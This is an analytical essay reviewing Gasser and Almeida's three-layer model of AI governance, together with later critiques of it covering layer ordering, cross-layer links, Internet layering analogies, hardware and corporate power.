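Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, returned to the subject in a book chapter whose manuscript dates from March 2024. The three layers do not reappear. He cites the 2017 article once, in a note to a remark that AI governance involves many levels, actors and methods. By then there were hundreds of sets of ethical principles and legislative proposals to describe, and he sorts approaches along four spectrums:

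- Sectoral or horizontal: a government can write rules for particular sectors, as the United Kingdom did, or for AI across all its uses, as the EU did in the AI Act.
- Soft or hard law: Japan and Singapore relied heavily on guidelines and other voluntary measures, while the EU, Canada and Brazil were pursuing binding legislation.
- Outcomes or procedures: rules can set a goal such as safety and leave the means open, or prescribe steps such as risk management.
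- Principles or detailed rules: the OECD's AI principles are an example of the former, and China's interim measures on generative AI of the latter.

He warns that real approaches are mixed. For instance, the AI Act is horizontal hard law, but it relies on technical standards and exists alongside sector-specific rules.

Gasser also groups norms by function. Constraining norms restrict what people may do with AI, such as through bans or checks before a product goes on sale. Enabling norms promote AI development, such as through subsidies or "sandboxes" where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Leveling norms correct imbalances. His examples include transparency duties, which address information asymmetry. A transparency duty has this function in both a voluntary standard and a statute, so the same function can appear in more than one layer of the 2017 model.

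He then looks for patterns that recur in different countries' rules, such as protecting established rights or fostering innovation. He writes that these patterns "do not make up a hierarchy", and he compares the whole field to a tropical garden rather than a formal one. He does not criticise the earlier model. Modularity remains, but the modules are now tools such as risk assessments and codes of practice, which countries could share or make compatible without adopting the same laws.

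The chapter also supports Mäntymäki and colleagues' decision to add an organisational layer. Gasser reports pre-GDPR research on privacy in the United States and Europe, which found that leadership support and professional culture were critical to the results, whatever a country's legal approach. A model that contains only standards, principles and laws has no obvious place for these factors.

Gasser describes a study in which he, Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider used the functional categories to compare several hundred AI laws and regulations that were proposed, rejected or enacted over seven years. The American ones tended to be more enabling than the European ones. Sorting the laws by the 2017 layers could not have revealed this difference, because they would all belong to the social and legal layer.

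## Objections to dividing AI governance into layers

Gasser left the three layers out of his later work without explaining why. Other writers have stated their objections to layers explicitly. Some criticise the 2017 model directly, while others wrote about the Internet, but their arguments also apply to AI governance.

### The order of the layers

Ihsan, Siadari and colleagues (2026), in *Society-oriented AI governance*, keep the model's three layers but object to the order in which they think it builds them. They read the 2017 article as arranging the layers "hierarchically and sequentially", with technical standards first, ethical principles next, and social norms and law last. They argue that harm occurs before the last step. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, children used it without age controls, students used it to cheat, and people in psychological distress received replies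 that made no allowance for their condition. Ihsan and colleagues attribute these problems to a lack of rules and institutions at the point where the public uses the system, rather than to a flaw in ChatGPT's underlying model or a lack of principles at the company.

They conclude that people should develop all three layers at once, with each prompting changes in the others. Their plan is a grid of three layers and four steps: research, drafting, piloting, and implementation with monitoring. They want work to proceed in all twelve cells and incident reports to feed back into research.

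Ihsan and colleagues also use the layers to diagnose problems. Their table assigns each problem to the layer where its main cause lies, and they would look for the remedy there too. It places unreliable results and insecure systems in the technical layer, autonomous weapons and missing consent to data collection in the ethical layer, and job losses and algorithmic manipulation in the social layer. Sorting problems this way should keep people from, for example, applying a technical fix to unemployment.

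The table works less well for problems with several causes. Environmental harm appears in all three columns, as the impact of training large models, as an unequal distribution of risks, and as damage to the communities around AI infrastructure. A single data centre could cause all three, so a town council could not tell from the table where to start. Autonomous weapons are in the ethical column, but principles alone are unlikely to restrain an army. Ihsan and colleagues call the table illustrative, and it is more useful for raising questions than for diagnosing problems.

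Their distinction between two kinds of deployment is more helpful. In what they call the 4-actors model, AI passes from researchers to companies to professionals and only then to the public. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool has medical training and a licence to lose, and can catch some of the tool's mistakes. The 3-actors model has no such professional. It covers consumer chatbots, image generators and the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. The duties a professional would have carried must then pass to the company or the state. Ihsan and colleagues want companies in this position to:

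- assess the effects on likely users before release
- explain the system in language that non-experts understand
- adapt access to the user's age and situation
- keep collecting reports of harm afterwards

The same chatbot can fit both models, since a doctor may use it at work and a patient at home, so the duties have to depend on the setting as well as the product. The ethical and social layers also merge in the 3-actors model, which leaves only two layers in the case that the scheme's designers consider most common.

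The objection is only half right about the 2017 article, which does not require legislators to wait until the ethical layer is finished. Gasser and Almeida do stack the layers, and they suggest that legislation for mature applications could come later. But they call the layers "interacting", present the timing as an option, and expect new norms to build on existing law.

The actual course of events roughly followed their suggestion:

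| Date | Event | Layer in the 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply | Social and legal |
| 2019 | OECD AI principles | Ethical |
| 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI | Ethical |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None |
| 2023 | Risk management guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and from ISO | Mainly technical |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act | Social and legal |
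| January 2026 | California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, takes effect | Social and legal |

Principles and voluntary guidance came first and laws specific to AI came later, although a general law, the GDPR, already covered some uses of AI. ChatGPT was released in between, 19 months before the EU adopted its AI Act. This supports the claim that public use can grow faster than legislation. It also shows a problem with waiting for applications to be "mature", because a product can reach a huge audience before then. Ihsan and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT had over 300 million weekly users by late 2024.

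The timeline does not show that working on all the layers at once would have prevented the harm. Ihsan and colleagues note that the NIST framework and the AI Act were already in development while ChatGPT spread. They criticise both for targeting developers and organisations rather than use by the general public, which is an objection to the rules' content more than their timing. They also think nobody can fully anticipate how people will use a general-purpose system, so an earlier law might have missed the same problems.

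The critics acknowledge that their objection would be weaker if there were evidence that rules for the social layer protect people just as well when introduced after the other layers. They offer no such comparison. Their objection is a good reason not to postpone legislation on products that go straight to the public, but it is not an argument against dividing governance into three layers.

### Links across the layers

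A different objection is that the parts of AI governance depend on each other too much for anyone to separate them. The best evidence comes from two writers who favour layers. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, wanted to make sense of the growing number of international bodies and initiatives on AI. Both work on AI at Israel's National Digital Agency. They use technology layers, meaning layers of the thing being governed:

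- The infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud computing.
- The logical layer contains AI models, software and the protocols that connect them.
- The social layer contains the applications and the people and institutions that use them.

Sabbah and Uziel call the ethical layer in Gasser's model valuable, but they think a simpler scheme better reflects how companies see the technology. They adapted theirs from Benkler's *From Consumers to Users* (2000), which divided the communications system into physical infrastructure, software and content. Leaving ethics out makes sense in a stack of technologies, because nobody builds or buys ethics as a component.

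They place California's frontier AI law in the logical layer because its main provisions apply to the developers of frontier models. They split the EU's AI Act, placing its rules on high-risk applications mostly in the social layer and its transparency rules for foundation models in the logical layer. Gasser and Almeida's model would put all of these rules in the social and legal layer. Their scheme classifies a rule by the part of the technology it targets, while Gasser and Almeida's classifies it by the kind of instrument it is, so a regulator could use both.

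Sabbah and Uziel concede that some important parts of AI span more than one layer. AI agents combine planning, which belongs to the logical layer, with actions in the social layer. Data come from people's activities, are stored in data centres and shape models. A rule about fair outcomes may require a developer to change the data used for training. For example, if an insurer buys its pricing model from another company, a rule on premiums binds the insurer, but only the developer can retrain the model. Sabbah and Uziel suggest treating agents and data as "cross-layer verticals" alongside the layers.

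How much of modularity's benefit remains depends partly on how many pairs of tasks in different modules are directly linked. Sorting twelve tasks into three modules of four cuts the connections to track from 66 to 21 if none of the 48 such pairs are linked. Each direct link adds one connection, so the total rises to 33 if a quarter of the pairs are linked and to 45 if half are. The advantage disappears only when 45 of the 48 pairs are linked.

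This calculation is too optimistic because it depends on people knowing which pairs have direct links. To find out, somebody has to examine all 48 pairs, which is the work that modules are supposed to save. Listing data and agents as exceptions helps, since known exceptions take little work to handle, but people still have to search for any links that are not listed.

People who work on a single module may be badly placed to find ethical problems. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom saw ethical questions as outside their responsibility. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers explain that modular development "fractures the knowledge" people would need to answer such questions. An engineer who reuses a component may not know whether its training data were biased, and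 the engineer who made it may not know how others will use it.

By contrast, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would help people identify and isolate problems. The two descriptions are compatible, because companies can divide the work into modules even though the effects of a mistake spread across them.

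These studies are about building AI, not governing it, but a standards committee could make the same mistake as the engineers and assume that the ethical questions belong to another layer.

Gasser and Almeida could rightly reply that they always expected instruments to work together across layers, but every link across layers reduces the benefit of modularity. The model still provides a division of labour. Engineers, ethicists and legislators each have a main task and know which other groups to consult, but they cannot safely ignore what those groups are doing.

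### The comparison with the Internet

One objection is that the model relies on the Internet's reputation for managing complexity but lacks the mechanism behind it. On the Internet, engineers specify what may pass from one layer to the next. Yoo gives the similar example of a USB printer, to which a computer sends data in an agreed format regardless of how the printer works. The layers of AI governance have no equivalent of this format, so a change in one could require changes anywhere in the others.

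Yoo warns that in debates about Internet policy, engineering concepts can give "a veneer of technological legitimacy" to what is really a claim about values. He was thinking of people who judged a company's practice by whether it fit the Internet's layers, without asking whether it helped or harmed competition.

Yoo also discusses the drawbacks of layering, which Gasser and Almeida leave out. Each layer hides information that others could use to work more efficiently. He quotes David Clark as saying that layering brings "both a benefit and a penalty". Layering can also make a system hard to redesign, because changing the overall structure requires cooperation from people working in the layers above and below. Network operators already break strict layering for good reasons. Spam filters, for instance, read the contents of messages that a strictly layered network would hide from them.

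Yoo therefore advises against writing any particular set of layers into law. Gasser and Almeida do not propose this, so the warning applies mainly to anyone who wants to turn their model into a fixed structure of agencies or procedures.

Solum and Chung (2004) view layers more favourably, arguing in *The Layers Principle* that Internet regulators should "respect the integrity of the layers". They number six layers, from content (1) through applications, transport, the Internet Protocol and links to the physical network (6). They say a regulation should not force one layer to treat data differently because of information available only in another. It should also act as close as possible to the layer where the problem occurs, and they measure this distance as the difference between the two layers' numbers.

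Their example is a government that cuts the country's cables to keep out pornography. The cables are at layer 1 and the pornography is at layer 6, so the distance is 5, the largest possible. The measure blocks too much, including baseball scores and scholarly papers, and also too little, because people can still get pornography by telephone or satellite.

Solum and Chung allow exceptions to this rule when regulators have a compelling reason to cross layers, such as a serious threat to national defence, and have considered alternatives that would not cross them. Solum and Chung reject weighing each case separately, because one exception does little damage but many together could destroy the openness that made it cheap to invent things like the World Wide Web.

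Solum and Chung's principle of keeping layers separate would be a poor guide for Gasser and Almeida's model. A law that requires insurers to pass a technical audit connects the top layer to the bottom one, the greatest distance in a stack of three, but the model is meant for such combinations. The principle suits layers that engineers deliberately kept separate. Solum and Chung recognise this limit, and describe even Benkler's broader communication layers as "descriptive categories" with no general requirement of separation.

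Their concern about badly aimed rules is still relevant to technology layers. They cite a 1984 case in which television copyright owners sued Sony because viewers used its video recorders to copy programmes. The US Supreme Court did not hold Sony liable, since the recorders had substantial lawful uses. Similarly, limiting chip sales would be a poor way to stop insurers from discriminating, because it would burden hospitals and weather forecasters, and insurers could still discriminate using a spreadsheet.

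Governance could acquire some interfaces of its own. Agarwal and Nene cite IEEE 7001, a standard that sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. A legislature could require a certain level and leave the method to engineers, much as a computer leaves the details of printing to the printer. The choice of what to measure would matter, however, because regulators who received only a system's overall accuracy could not see whether most of the errors affected one group of people.

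Until such interfaces are common, the objection to treating the model as an application of network engineering holds. The Internet's success is not evidence for the layers, though they may still be useful categories.

### Conflicts, hardware and corporate power

Gasser and Almeida do not say which layer takes priority when layers conflict, although their own insurance example contains such a conflict. They condemn pricing by age, which EU law allowed. They imply part of an answer by requiring any model to fit into existing law, so a company cannot disregard a statute to follow a conflicting voluntary standard. This requirement does not settle what a company should do when the law permits something that violates an ethical principle, or whether a legislature should change the law.

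Ihsan and colleagues propose that disputes go to a board representing researchers, companies, professionals, civil society and government. The board would send technical and factual disputes to independent experts and leave those about values or policy to the government's representatives. This is more than the 2017 model offers, but someone has to decide which kind of dispute each one is. An actuary and a customer, for example, may disagree about whether the fairness of a premium is a matter of calculation or of justice.

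Computing hardware is also missing from the three layers, although Gasser and Almeida's introduction lists it among the parts of every AI system. Sabbah and Uziel base a whole layer on it, and they would consider extending that layer to energy and minerals. They point to Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States and eight partner countries began in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain.

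The technical layer includes data and algorithms but omits computing hardware. One defense is that the model sorts governance instruments and a chip is not an instrument, but that reasoning would also exclude data and algorithms. An official who used the layer as a checklist would remember to ask about an insurer's data, but not about who controls the computers.

Corporate power is a more serious gap in the model, because earlier writers had used layers to study it. Benkler examined each layer to see whether people would produce and exchange information themselves or only choose from what companies offered. He looked, for instance, at rules on access to cable networks and at copyright owners' attempts to control software. Yoo adds that a company can gain market power in any layer, citing the antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google. Sabbah and Uziel write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google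 run cloud services, host their own AI models and develop leading applications, and that no single organisation can oversee all of this.

Gasser and Almeida begin their article by noting that Google and Facebook use AI to control access to information. But their model treats companies as participants who share responsibility with everyone else, and it does not account for how much influence each participant has. The same company could help draft a technical standard, publish ethical principles and lobby legislators. The three layers would then look like separate checks on the company, even though it had influenced all of them.

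Ihsan and colleagues take this risk more seriously. Their board would reserve seats for civil society, require government approval for binding rules, and undergo regular independent review. They admit that these measures would reduce the influence of powerful companies but not eliminate it. The board would also be self-regulatory, with the government as one member among equals, so much would depend on whether the government was willing to use its power over binding rules.

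Gasser and Almeida would probably reply to these objections that their model is a heuristic, and that a heuristic can leave things out. This is reasonable, but it implies that the model cannot settle which rule prevails or show that a government has divided responsibilities well. A heuristic can only help people notice and organise what matters, and nobody has tested whether this one does. The reply is weakest for hardware and corporate power, because people who rely on the model to remind them of what matters may overlook both.
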